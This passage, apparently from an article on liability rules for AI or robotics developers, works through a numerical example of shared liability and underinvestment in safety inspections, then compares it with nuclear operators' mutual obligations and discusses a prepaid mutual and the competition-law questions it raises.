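Suppose one of five developers, a start-up with $1 billion, has a 1% chance of causing $21 billion of harm. The other four would owe the remaining $20 billion, or $5 billion each, so each expects to lose $50 million. An inspection that cost $60 million and halved the chance of disaster would save the four firms $100 million in total. But it would save each firm only $25 million, so none of them would pay for it unless they agreed to share the cost.

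Nuclear operators have lived under a similar rule since 1975, when Congress made them all contribute after any accident whose costs exceed the first layer of insurance. Trout points out that they didn't set up an effective way of policing each other until after Three Mile Island. He suspects that a bill that comes only after a disaster is too easy to ignore beforehand, and prefers a mutual because its members pay in advance and vote for its board. Legislators would have to exempt cooperation between the members from competition law, at least for safety. Someone would also have to watch how the firms used the exemption, because four large developers voting on a start-up's safety requirements might want to keep a competitor's robots off the street as well as make them safer.
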